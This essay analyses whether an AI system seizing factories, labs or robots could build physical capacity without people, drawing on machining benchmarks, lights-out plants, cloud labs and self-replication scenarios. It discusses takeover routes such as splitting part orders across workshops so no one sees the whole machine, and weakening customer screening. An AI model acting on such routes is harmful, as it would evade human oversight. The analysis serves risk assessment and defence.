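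Most parts need clamping more than once, because a three-axis mill cuts only from above and somebody has to turn the block to reach its other sides. *MillBill* (2026), a test of AI systems that program mills, used 100 parts from a public library of designs. Its planning software planned 430 clamping positions, an average of more than four per part. With only one position allowed, the simulated mill got 66.4 per cent of the surface right on average, compared with 97.4 per cent when the parts could be turned. However good the program for the bracket is, a large part of the result may depend on a person or robot turning it over.

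Cutting needs only the program, power and coolant, but the cutters wear out. Many mills can replace a worn cutter with a fresh one from a magazine, but somebody has to fill the magazine. A probe can measure the bracket while it is still in the machine. The bracket then has to be taken out, have its sharp edges removed and be bolted to its pump.

| Step | What does it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
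| Design file | Command | A description of the part |
| Toolpath | Command | Software, and knowledge of the mill and its cutters |
| Loading the steel | A person, or automation already installed | A blank of the right size and grade |
| Fixturing | A person, or automation already installed | Clamps that fit the part |
| Cutting | Command | Power, coolant and a sharp cutter |
| Replacing worn cutters | Automation already installed, until the spares run out | A stocked magazine |
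| Inspection | Automation already installed for dimensions, a person for unusual faults | A probe or gauge |
| Removal | A person, or automation already installed | Somewhere to put the part |
| Finishing | Mostly a person | Tools for removing burrs, and sometimes a coating |
| Assembly | Mostly a person | All the other parts |

Commands alone complete three of the ten steps. In a workshop that already has a loading robot and a probe, software can handle several more. An intruder could use that equipment but could not add it remotely to a workshop that lacks it.

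The physical steps can also cause failures in the steps that commands do well. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that a correct program can still cause a collision if somebody has changed the fixture or the dimensions of the block. A remote programmer therefore needs to have a good design and to know what is currently in the vice.

Metal 3D printing lets the file control more of the work. In a common method, the machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder and a laser melts one slice of the part into it, repeating until the part is complete. The printer needs no cutters or part-specific clamps, so commands can switch it between very different shapes. People usually still load the powder, lift out the finished plate, clean off the loose powder, heat-treat the metal and cut the part free. Surfaces that have to fit other parts often need milling afterwards, which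 requires clamping the part.

3D printing is also a tiny share of manufacturing. Industry estimates put sales for 3D printing of both plastic and metal at about $15 billion in 2024. Manufacturers worldwide add roughly $16 trillion of value a year, so the share is about 0.1 per cent, and metal printing is only part of that. Sales and value added are different measures, but no plausible correction would make the share large.

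### AI that programs the mill

AI has improved quickly at the steps that involve only information. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early comparison, which found that GPT-4 could write correct programs mostly for simple operations such as drilling and relied heavily on user guidance.

*MillBill* tested systems on a much harder task. Each system received the design of a part, the block of metal and a list of available cutters, and had to produce complete programs. The researchers simulated the cutting and measured how much of the finished surface lay within 0.1 millimetres of the design. Three of the systems were AI agents that wrote their own code for the geometry. In the MillBill system itself, a small language model chooses the operations and cutters, while conventional software calculates every path.

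| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Parts scored |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 99 |
| Agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 100 |
| Agent using the small open model Qwen3.8-27B | 7.9% | 82 |
| MillBill, using the same Qwen model | 97.4% | 100 |
| MillBill with no language model | 97.0% | 100 |

The uncut blocks would have scored 10.6 per cent because some of their surface already matched the design, so the Qwen agent did worse than not cutting at all. The last row matters more for the question of seized machinery, because it shows that conventional geometric software achieved nearly all of the score by itself and the language model added less than half a percentage point. Factory owners could have had most of this ability without a language model, and their machinists still have work to do.

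The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two leading models. Their agents had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on their programs, whereas MillBill could simulate a result and correct it, making up to three attempts. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 millimetres, the Astra agent scored slightly higher, 90.2 per cent against 89.3.

The scores are also shares of surface, so they are a poor guide to how many parts would be usable. If the bolt holes make up 2.6 per cent of the bracket's surface and all of them are in the wrong place, the bracket scores 97.4 per cent but doesn't fit the pump. The simulation also left out clamping, collisions with fixtures, vibration, and the bending and wear of cutters, which are mostly the things a machinist deals with.

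*Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) raised a different objection, that language models work mainly on text and cannot see the machine they are programming. That is less true now, since the agents in the *MillBill* test could view images. A similar system with a camera in the workshop might detect a badly seated block, but it would still need someone to reseat it.

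Programming parts is one of many jobs in a factory. In *Agent Manufacturing*, Zhang (2026) expects AI agents to take over much of the coordination that engineers and planners do, such as interpreting orders, scheduling machines and finding the cause of faults. Zhang also cites a 2025 survey of AI agents in industrial automation, in which 75 per cent of the systems were at middle stages of technical development and only 9.1 per cent came with evidence related to deployment. Models have improved since then, so those figures may be too pessimistic now, but in May 2026 Zhang still judged the technology to be far from reliable enough for industry.

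### Factories that run in the dark

A lights-out factory, or a lights-out shift, runs with no workers on the production floor. Existing lights-out factories are the best evidence for the view that physical production can do without people. MTU's airfoil process can run for up to 66 hours, according to *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026), an article by the consultancy Roland Berger. Liebherr, which supplied MTU's pallet store, says one employee there looks after four machining cells, where one person used to operate one or two machines.

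Other figures are less reliable. La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados* collects claims about three well-known plants without saying how anyone checked them. Wu and Hong (2026) visited a workshop of the Chinese company Shenyang Machine Tool for the Xinhua news agency, and their article, *探访“黑灯工厂”*, repeats what the company's managers told them.

| Plant | Product | Claimed time without people on the floor | People who remain | Source |
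|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTU, Germany | Airfoils | Up to 66 hours | One for four machining cells | Roland Berger, Liebherr |
| FANUC, Japan | Industrial robots | 30 days | Not stated | La Gaceta |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | Phones | Continuous | Technicians and software developers in a control room | La Gaceta |
| Philips, Netherlands | Shavers | None claimed | Nine, with 128 robot arms | La Gaceta |
| Shenyang Machine Tool, China | Large machined parts | Round the clock | Not stated | Wu and Hong |

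The claims are not always consistent. La Gaceta reports that the Xiaomi plant makes about one phone a second, day and night, but also that it can make 10 million a year. One a second would come to about 31.5 million a year. Roland Berger gives the lower figure as an estimate and calls the plant "nearly fully automated". The plant assembles phones from components that other factories make.

MTU's 66 hours is roughly the time from Friday afternoon to Monday morning, and the size of the pallet store sets the limit. Liebherr says the store's 250 slots can supply the machines for at least that long. At the same rate, a year without people would take about 33,000 slots, which people would have to fill beforehand. Even FANUC's 30 days, if the claim is accurate, is only a twelfth of a year. An AI system that needed production to continue for years would have to arrange restocking every few days or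 weeks.

The staff who remain do the jobs that an intruder would find hardest to replace. The nine people at Philips check samples, step in when a robot arm fails, and reprogram and adjust the lines when the company launches a new shaver. Makuta, an American maker of tiny plastic parts, needs people only to set up the machines for each production run, according to the trade association AMT. This setup takes little labour, but an intruder who wanted the factory to make a different product would gain nothing from taking it over unless someone did it.

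Roland Berger finds that lights-out shifts work best where a plant makes large numbers of a few kinds of component. Assembly remains the bottleneck because products vary and cables, tubes and packaging bend in the robot's grip. Although the consultancy sells advice on automation, it describes the lights-out factory as an aspiration for most manufacturers. TWI, an engineering research organisation, also says that relatively few factories are truly unmanned, and suggests that people may still be best at solving problems as they come up.

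Versatile plants therefore tend to need people, whereas an intruder would want one that could run without them. The phone factory can leave its assembly line to robots because the line makes only phones. A workshop that takes varied orders can make hundreds of different parts, but it relies on machinists to change the clamps.

Some owners are narrowing the gap. At MTU the robot receives clamping fixtures and gripper parts from the same store as the workpieces, so it can change those too. In Shenyang, driverless vehicles bring workpieces to more than a dozen large machining centres, where robot arms pick them up and clamp them. A manager there said the automated line had raised efficiency by 50 per cent. An intruder who seized such a workshop would gain more power to build than one who seized BMW's body shop, and manufacturers short of labour have good reason to set up more of these workshops.

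Wu and Hong also visited an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, where staff control the whole process from a room two kilometres away and robots inspect and clean the plant. An operator can evidently run an entire site of this kind remotely, at least between repairs. But the plant grinds and processes ore, so a remote operator has no use for it without a steady supply of rock and a steelworks to take the product.

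### Ordering a part instead of seizing a machine

Someone who wants a bracket can order one without access to a mill. Contract manufacturers such as Xometry and Protolabs quote prices for design files that customers upload, then deliver the finished part by courier. The workshop's staff do the clamping, finishing and packing, so all ten steps get done. An AI system with money and a plausible business could obtain more useful parts this way than by hijacking the same workshop, whose machinists would notice strange work on their machines.

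This is a form of work for pay, and it has the same weakness. The manufacturer can refuse a file, ask what the part is for or stop deliveries, and it has a record of who paid and where the part went. But it will refuse only if someone recognises a reason to, and people can tell little from a bracket about what it will hold. A buyer could also spread an order over many workshops so that nobody at any one of them saw the whole machine. The parts would then have to be assembled somewhere, and assembly is the step that manufacturers have found hardest to automate.

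Ordering a whole machine in pieces would also test the buyer's designs. If the machine has 300 custom parts and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit the first time is about 5 per cent. But on average only three would be wrong, and the buyer could correct and reorder those. The errors would delay a patient buyer by some weeks, provided that somebody at the assembly site could tell which parts were at fault.

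Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, has already hired a furniture contractor, so an AI agent can buy physical work. Contract manufacturers may come to use agents as well. Zhang describes a partly hypothetical order for a medical device housing, to be delivered in eleven weeks. A design agent finds two features that would be hard to mould and proposes alternatives. Other agents choose the material and the mould, find that the best press is busy, and split a job between two machines to free it. A human engineer approves the design before any of this goes ahead.

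That approval is one point where someone might notice that an order makes no sense. If a manufacturer removed the approval step to save time, refusal would be less likely, even though workers would still run the machines.

### Converting a car factory

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* has car factories switch to making robots, explained the idea to Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. He argued that robots probably need much the same kinds of components and materials as cars, so a rich company with superintelligent AI would buy car factories, or partner with them, and convert them to make factory, mining and construction robots. According to the interview's summary, this could create a robot economy within months, and the expansion could go about five times as fast as American mobilisation in the Second World War.

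Kokotajlo's claim is about how quickly a willing owner could convert an existing industry to a new product, not about software doing so by remote control. He expects the company to pay millions of people at first, including unskilled workers whom the AI system would coach through their phones. War and pandemic both offer precedents for such a conversion. Tesla has since provided a more direct one by replacing a car line in Fremont, California, with a line for its humanoid robot, Optimus.

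| Conversion | Began | First products | Output | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, five plants in the eastern United States, to naval aircraft | January 1942 | Late summer 1942 | More than 7,500 Avenger bombers by 1945, and thousands of fighters | Tens of thousands |
| General Motors and Ventec, a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, to ventilators | March 2020 | April 2020 | 30,000 by about the end of August 2020 | About 1,000 |
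| Tesla, a car line in Fremont, to Optimus robots | May 2026 | October 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The first two conversions started from products that already worked. Grumman had designed the aircraft and sent General Motors complete planes with temporary fasteners so that the car workers could take them apart and study them. General Motors built only a handful of Avengers in 1942 and thousands later. Ventec was already making ventilators and taught General Motors how to build them. Ventilators are also small enough to assemble at a bench, so the plant needed much less new equipment than a car line would.

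Tesla's case is the closest to Kokotajlo's scenario. The last cars left the line in early May, and about five and a half months later, on 21 October, Tesla told shareholders that robot production had begun, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). *Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X* (2026) reported that the company had hoped to start in late July or August, so it was two or three months late. It had also already been running a pilot line for the robot. Even so, Tesla converted a car line to robot production within months, without superintelligent help.

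Tesla stripped out almost all of the old line in 46 days, as Dnistran reports in *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*. Heavy machines broke up concrete channels in the floor, and workers removed the old robots and conveyors. The replacement includes production lines from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components, according to Cailian Press's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026). Tesla reused the building, its location and presumably some of its workforce, but under the four uses of a seized machine, the project counts as building new capacity.

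Starting production is also much easier than reaching a high rate. Tesla says its Optimus line is in an early phase and has given no production figures. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, aims for 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, but warned that output would grow slowly and that the robot's reliability still needed work. The first robots go to an internal programme that collects training data, and Tesla plans to give them factory jobs later.

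Supply may be the largest problem. Each robot has about 10,000 different parts, and Infobae reports that Tesla called it the hardest product it had ever tried to scale up, blaming the lack of an existing supply chain for humanoid robots. If each part independently had a 99.99 per cent chance of being in stock on a given day, the line would have everything it needed on only 37 per cent of days. Stocks and shared suppliers would raise that figure, but someone would first have to build up the stocks. Kokotajlo relies on the similarity of cars and robots, which seems to hold better for broad types of material and component than for particular parts.

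A superintelligent planner would presumably do better than Tesla. It could order equipment earlier, find suppliers faster and make fewer design mistakes. One-fifth of the roughly seven months General Motors took to fly its first fighter is about six weeks, roughly how long Tesla took just to clear the floor. More crews could also shorten that, until they got in each other's way. But the speed would come from more people, trucks and machinery on the site, and an AI system could get those from an owner or a government that wanted the conversion. Controlling the old welding robots would contribute almost nothing, since they would be among the first things removed.

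### From files to production

Flexible machines widen redirection more than they widen the other three uses. A mill or metal printer can switch between many shapes on command, within the limits of its size, its material, and the available clamps and cutters. This also helps a little with keeping other equipment running, because a mill can make a new bracket or shaft for a broken pump. Milled metal can't replace chips, rubber seals or motor windings, so a data centre would still need many other suppliers. For building new capacity, the machines provide some of the parts, but the other parts, the assembly and the site have to come from elsewhere, as they did in Fremont.

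However flexible a machine is, an intruder cannot supply it with steel blanks, metal powder, coolant or fresh cutters over a network. Fitting clamps for an unfamiliar part, repairing the mill and delivering the finished part also require physical access. An intruder who took over a fully stocked, unattended workshop on a Friday evening might get a weekend's production if the clamps happened to suit the new parts, but staff would find the parts still on their pallets on Monday morning.

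## Whether automated laboratories would close the gap

An AI system that could not get a part or a material might try to invent a way to do without it. For example, a new kind of chip that simpler machines could make would need a shorter supply chain. If the system had a 99 per cent chance of controlling each step, cutting the chain from 400 steps to 100 would raise its chance of controlling all of them from below 2 per cent to about 37 per cent. Inventing such a chip would take experiments, and most experiments require physical work, some of which automated laboratories can do.

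A laboratory is also better suited to remote control than a mill, because its main product is data, so nobody has to collect a finished part.

### Laboratories for hire

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for remote customers, who send their instructions as code. Tobias and Wahab (2025) point out in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* that these laboratories are highly automated but still employ technicians for tasks that are too hard to automate or not worth automating. The technicians do these tasks in as robot-like a way as possible. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. A customer can combine the two by having an AI system write the instructions for a cloud laboratory.

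Few cloud laboratories are available for hire. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only a handful of commercial ones. According to the essay, most of the 15 organisations that RAND had listed worldwide run platforms for their own use. Contracts with Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the largest providers, reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Another provider, Strateos, has closed its public service and now sets up private laboratories on its clients' premises.

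New customers also need the provider's staff to help them adapt their experiments, because each provider has its own programming language and instruments. According to the essay, this is worthwhile mainly for people who want to run the same procedure a great many times.

### One run from instruction to result

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published an experiment of this repetitive kind. They connected the AI model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so the brightness of a sample shows how much protein it contains.

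In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design mixtures in batches for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, along with control samples. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, and so many failed that the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. Other software turned the accepted designs into robot instructions, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written.

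Staff then prepared the ingredients and loaded them along with the plates. Each instrument stood on its own cart, and robot arms and a track moved the plates from cart to cart. The robots dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm (usually for 20 hours) and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on what they might mean and designed the next batch.

The system tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates in six months. Smith and colleagues found fundamental design faults in only two of 480 plates. In one, a unit conversion error left the test wells with nothing but two sugars. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the best published figure of $698.

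Staff obtained that headline figure by retesting the best recipes by hand in small tubes, where yields are higher than in the robots' plates. The $698 comes from another group's published results, so nobody tested the two recipes side by side.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA account for more than 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier recipe. The best new recipes all use the laboratory's standard amounts of both, which are smaller than those in the earlier recipe, so part of the saving seems to come from the laboratory's set-up. Halfway through the project, staff also improved the extract and the DNA, and GPT-5 gained internet access and a copy of the paper with the $698 result. Performance then jumped, but it is hard to credit any one change because several happened at once. GPT-5 did contribute, since before it had that paper it suggested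 several ingredients that turned out to be important to the earlier group's result.

People did more than load the machines. GPT-5 reported early on that supposedly identical wells gave very different results. Staff traced part of the problem to ingredients that clumped or dispensed badly, and reformulated them after tests by hand. They also bought many of the ingredients that GPT-5 requested. It also requested various enzymes, but most were not on sale, so the experiment went ahead without them. The paper lists 46 authors from Ginkgo, although that doesn't show how many hours each worked.

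### How autonomous the laboratories are

Tobias and Wahab use a five-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with set tasks | Robots that dispense liquids |
| 2 | Also does some of the thinking, such as planning a protocol | Planning software |
| 3 | Runs repeated cycles of experiment and learning, with people stepping in for anomalies | Most current self-driving laboratories |
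| 4 | Also writes protocols and revises the hypotheses that people gave it | A few advanced systems, such as A-Lab |
| 5 | Does all the research, while people set broad goals, restock it and maintain it | None |

The OpenAI–Ginkgo system probably belongs at Level 3. GPT-5 formed its own hypotheses, as a Level 4 system does, but people wrote all the protocols.

Published scales of laboratory autonomy disagree, so a level means little unless the scale is named. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places A-Lab at Level 5, which it defines as full autonomy. The scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) places a system that runs its own experiments on a question set by people only at Level 3. That paper also treats autonomy as separate from reliability, since a fully autonomous laboratory can still make bad decisions.

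None of these scales measures independence from suppliers. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, which adapted the driving scale to biology, says that reliance on outside reagents and instruments does not count against autonomy. Tobias and Wahab describe a second scale that rates the hardware separately, and even its top level leaves restocking, resetting and maintenance to people. A laboratory could therefore have the highest rating and still stop work if a delivery did not arrive.

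Handling faults is a problem even in well-stocked laboratories. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, call autonomous systems brittle in the face of clogs, contamination or unexpected solids in a liquid, which experienced technicians deal with routinely. Engineers are working on "dark" laboratories that would detect and fix such faults themselves, but *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes robust recovery from faults as immature.

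A few automated laboratories have needed little human help. In a 2022 experiment that Tobias and Wahab summarise, a humanoid robot tested 143 ways of growing cells over 111 days without contaminating them. Other systems with similar software needed much more help. In another 2022 experiment, an AI model learned which reaction conditions gave the best yields, but people dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials into the machine and analysed the products.

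### A-Lab and its critics

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders of the kind used in batteries and ceramics. It became the best-known self-driving laboratory because its researchers reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, a claim they later had to reduce.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory worked. The researchers selected target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published papers proposed up to five recipes for each one. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Software used the scattering pattern, which is somewhat like a fingerprint, to judge which compounds the sample contained. If less than half the sample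 was the target, another program used the result to propose a better recipe.

After publication, other scientists questioned whether the X-ray patterns identified the compounds unambiguously, and whether the compounds were new. Different crystals can scatter X-rays in very similar ways. The predictions also assumed that each compound's atoms sit in a regular order, but in real samples some may be mixed up. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged both concerns. The corrected paper describes the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning absent from the data that trained its recipe software, which is a much weaker claim than being new to science.

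The corrected count is 36 successes from 57 targets. Of the other 21, 17 failed and four, which A-Lab had reported as successes, are inconclusive. The researchers checked all the patterns by hand and found the target in each of the 36, though many samples also contained large amounts of by-products. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a survey of the field, still repeats the original count of 41 out of 58.

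Making 36 compounds in 17 days is fast, but the errors matter because the laboratory made them while judging its own results, and people had to find them. An AI system working alone would need better instruments or judgement to avoid basing later experiments on compounds it had never made.

A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and only 30 per cent produced their target, although calculations had predicted that nearly all the targets were stable. Slow reactions explained 11 of the 17 compounds it failed to make. The software had no option to regrind a sample and heat it again, so the researchers did that by hand and obtained two of them. For three other targets, the calculations were probably wrong. Even for these fairly simple powders, with large databases to draw on, the predictions still needed a lot of correction from experiments.

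### What came out of the machines

Tobias and Wahab describe two other peer-reviewed systems that show how the work is divided. One, SAMPLE, used the Strateos cloud laboratory to improve enzymes. The other linked five self-driving laboratories to search for organic materials that work as lasers.

| System | What the AI chose | What the machines did | What people did | Result | Amount of material |
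|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Recipes | Mixed, heated and measured powders | Selected the targets, checked the results and reworked some failures | 36 compounds | Several grams a sample |
| SAMPLE | Enzyme variants to test | Made and tested them | Set up the search and compared four strategies for it | Enzymes that tolerate at least 12°C more heat | Not stated |
| Laser network | Experiments, and which laboratory should do each | Made compounds and measured their light | Built and linked the laboratories, with teams from at least nine institutions | 21 new laser materials | Not stated |
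| OpenAI–Ginkgo | Mixtures | Dispensed, incubated and measured them | Wrote protocols, prepared and loaded ingredients, and did the final tests | A cheaper recipe | 20 microlitres a reaction, less than a drop |

The AI systems chose experiments well. SAMPLE found its better enzymes after testing less than 2 per cent of possible combinations. But each system worked on a single type of problem, and Fox and Martens say such platforms seldom transfer to another type without re-engineering. To redesign chips, batteries and motors, an AI system would need many different laboratories, or one much more versatile than these.

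### From a sample to a supply

The results in the table are mostly knowledge, with small samples. Production capacity is the ability to make a material by the tonne, month after month. Moving from these results to that capacity, called scale-up, is a separate industrial task with its own equipment and failures.

The quantities involved are small. Four copies each of 36,000 mixtures, at 20 microlitres a copy, come to about 2.9 litres of liquid. Even if every well had yielded as much protein as the best recipes did on the plates, six months of work would have produced only about two grams. A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. If each made five grams of usable powder, a generous assumption, A-Lab would take about 26 years to make a tonne.

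Building more laboratories would not solve this, because a recipe that works in one small vessel may not work in another. Smith and colleagues tested the $422 recipe in three kinds of container, always with 20 microlitres of liquid. The liquid's surface area differed between containers, which affects how much oxygen reaches it. The next table adds what a gram would cost in each, calculated from the recipe's implied price of about $1,280 a litre.

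| Container | Surface for each unit of volume (mm² per mm³) | Protein (grams per litre) | Cost per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate with 384 wells | 1 | 0.29 | About $4,400 |
| Plate with 96 wells | 3 | 0.66 | About $1,900 |
| Small tube | 5 | 3.04 | $422 |

The same mixture costs about ten times as much per gram in one container as in another. Differences in surface area are probably not the whole reason, since the tubes and 96-well plates were shaken and most of the 384-well plates were not. Large vessels have even less surface for their volume. A tank ten times as long, wide and deep as another holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface, so air and heat no longer pass in and out easily. Engineers have to add stirrers, air supplies and cooling, then find out how these change the product.

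OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that yields can vary with scale, that people had to oversee protocol improvements and handle reagents, and that the team optimised the process for one protein. Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, and it produced enough of six to see in a standard test.

A full-size plant would also need other factories to supply it. Even for these tiny reactions, Ginkgo's staff prepared the cell extract and an outside company made most of the DNA. A full-size plant would need both in bulk.

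Laboratory discoveries can still be useful for building. Companies regularly scale up new materials, and they would gladly do so for a profitable one that an AI system had invented. An AI system could also use simulations and past plant data to avoid some of the trial and error. But the company would build the plant with its own engineers and contractors, so the AI system would have a discovery to sell and would still depend on people to build.

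### Manufacture that copies itself

Scale-up looks much easier if the product can copy itself, as living things do. A seed contains the instructions and machinery to build a tree, and the tree makes more seeds. If a microgram of some self-copying material doubled every day, it would weigh a tonne after 40 days. An AI system that could design such a material would need a laboratory only for the first sample, so the small output of cloud laboratories would no longer limit production.

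Self-copying machines are the most serious challenge to the argument that controlling machines gives little power to build. A self-copying machine gets its materials from its surroundings, replaces worn-out copies instead of repairing them, and contains its whole production chain. The multiplication in Kremer's model would still apply inside each copy, but a failed copy would not stop the others.

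Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this route seriously. In a scenario he has described, an AI system orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories and gets a person who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. They form a crude microscopic factory, which builds tougher machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves. In a conversation with Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra imagines a slower start, in which superintelligent systems in a data centre direct people and robots in laboratory research until they arrive at small, self-replicating, semi-biological machines. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon this could happen, and she thinks it is hard to show that the probability is very low. In Forethought's account of industrial growth, nanotechnology is the last phase.

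The pseudonymous writer titotal examined one version of the idea in a 2023 essay about "diamondoid" machines, which would be built atom by atom from diamond-like carbon. He found many simulations but very little experimental progress, and nothing close to a working machine. This is a strong objection to the view that diamondoid machines are nearly ready. It is a weaker objection to Cotra's semi-biological machines, because living cells are microscopic and already copy themselves.

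Cells are weaker evidence of what such machines could be made to do. Lee compares the problem with flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can also land on a branch. He accepts that something intelligent enough would probably find a way, but thinks this might require a different approach that takes decades to develop.

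Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than any person could discover radically new technology. The laboratories offer some evidence. GPT-5's last three rounds of experiments took two months, or about 20 days a round. If inventing a self-copying machine took 200 rounds, each dependent on the one before, the work would take about 11 years at that pace. The 20-hour incubations alone would take more than five months. More laboratories would allow more experiments in each round but would not speed up the chemistry.

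The figure of 200 rounds is a guess. A more intelligent system would learn more from each result and might need far fewer, and some experiments take minutes. But A-Lab's recipes for simple powders failed 70 per cent of the time. A machine that gathers energy, builds a copy of itself and does useful work has many more ways to fail, and there is no large database of earlier attempts to learn from.

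Self-copying machines would also need raw materials. Doubling a tonne of them in a tank would take another tonne of ingredients, which somebody would have to deliver. A machine that lived outdoors could collect its own, as plants do, but it would have to survive the weather, compete with other organisms and avoid being eaten. It would end the AI system's dependence on people only if it could also make equipment such as processors and transformers, or build something else that could. A harmful machine that could do neither would still add to the system's power to disrupt.

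### Customer and order screening

Yudkowsky's and Cotra's routes both start in laboratories owned by other people, who can refuse requests. Cloud laboratories and companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they request. Fox and Martens consider such checks feasible when a customer submits an experiment. They recommend reviewing protocols and ordered materials before anything runs, confirming the customer's institution, and giving fewer people the riskier kinds of access. For autonomous laboratories, they also recommend limiting the permitted goals and materials and requiring a person's approval before high-risk steps.

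Cloud laboratory providers already do some checking because new customers need so much help. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* says that providers would ask awkward questions about the protocol and its purpose if a customer wanted something dangerous. The essay ranks cloud laboratories well below its main concerns in biological security, and describes contract research companies, where people do the experiments for the customer, as a greater concern. Their staff supply the practical skill, which matters because AI advice alone did little for the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

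US rules on screening DNA orders are still developing. According to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026), the White House set out a federal framework in 2024 for screening orders and verifying customers. An executive order of May 2025 stressed the importance of screening and called for broader oversight, and by June 2026 leaders in Congress were building on these measures. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, recommends making screening universal, including for private-sector orders, and requiring a report when a customer fails the check. This suggests that the existing rules leave gaps.

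Screening works better against known dangers than new ones. A reviewer can compare an order with a list of hazards, but an early component of an unfamiliar machine might not resemble anything on it. Checking the customer would help more in that case, unless the customer was an honest company that had an AI system placing its orders.

The awkward questions that engineers now ask customers while setting up the machines may also disappear as the service improves. Tobias and Wahab expect cloud laboratories to offer AI agents that turn a plain-language request into a finished experiment, and they think the only real uncertainty is when. Such a service would remove the consultation that now puts a person between the customer and the robots, so providers would have to pay someone just to ask the questions.

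## Whether general-purpose robots would close the gap

Cloud laboratories, workshops and car plants all rely on people to load materials, change clamps and replace worn parts. A mobile robot with capable hands could do these jobs, and a remote party could command it as easily as it could command a milling machine. If such robots were common and dependable, they would undermine most of the argument that seized machines give little power to build.

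### Loading, fixing and repairing

A general-purpose robot can do many manual jobs in places designed for people and needs only new instructions to switch between them. Humanoid robots are the best-known kind, though a wheeled base with two arms could also qualify.

Commands alone completed three of the ten steps in making the steel bracket for a data-centre pump. A capable general-purpose robot could also load the steel, fit the clamps, refill the cutter magazine, file off the sharp edges and bolt the bracket to the pump. It could do this in a workshop with no other automation, then move on to the next machine. Whoever seized such a robot could therefore use it for many tasks directly, and could also do more with every machine it could reach.

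A general-purpose robot would also change the multiplication in Kremer's model, where a chain of 40 steps, each 95 per cent likely to work, has a 13 per cent chance of success. If the robot notices each failure and tries the step once more, with the same chance of success, each step works 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 90 per cent of the time. A third attempt raises the chain's success rate to 99.5 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because a failed attempt can ruin the part or damage the machine, and some jobs may be beyond the robot's hands.

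### Humanoid robots in 2026

Manufacturers sold about 7,000 humanoid robots for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the first count by the International Federation of Robotics, reported in The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*. The count includes robots that look human-like and work autonomously in places designed for people, even if they have no legs. It excludes consumer and military robots.

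Market researchers give higher numbers for the same year. Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots (TechNode, 2026), and IDC put shipments at about 18,000 (Jiemian, *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*). *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) puts the number built at more than 20,000, ten times as many as in 2024.

Estimates for the first half of 2026 disagree just as widely. TechNode puts worldwide humanoid robot shipments at about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a claim by the head of an industry body, who has an interest in a high count, that China alone shipped more than 40,000. Every count shows rapid growth.

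Morgan Stanley nearly doubled its 2026 forecast for China's humanoid robot shipments, from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Even the 90,000 that Bank of America expects worldwide would be a small number compared with ordinary industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and now operate 5 million.

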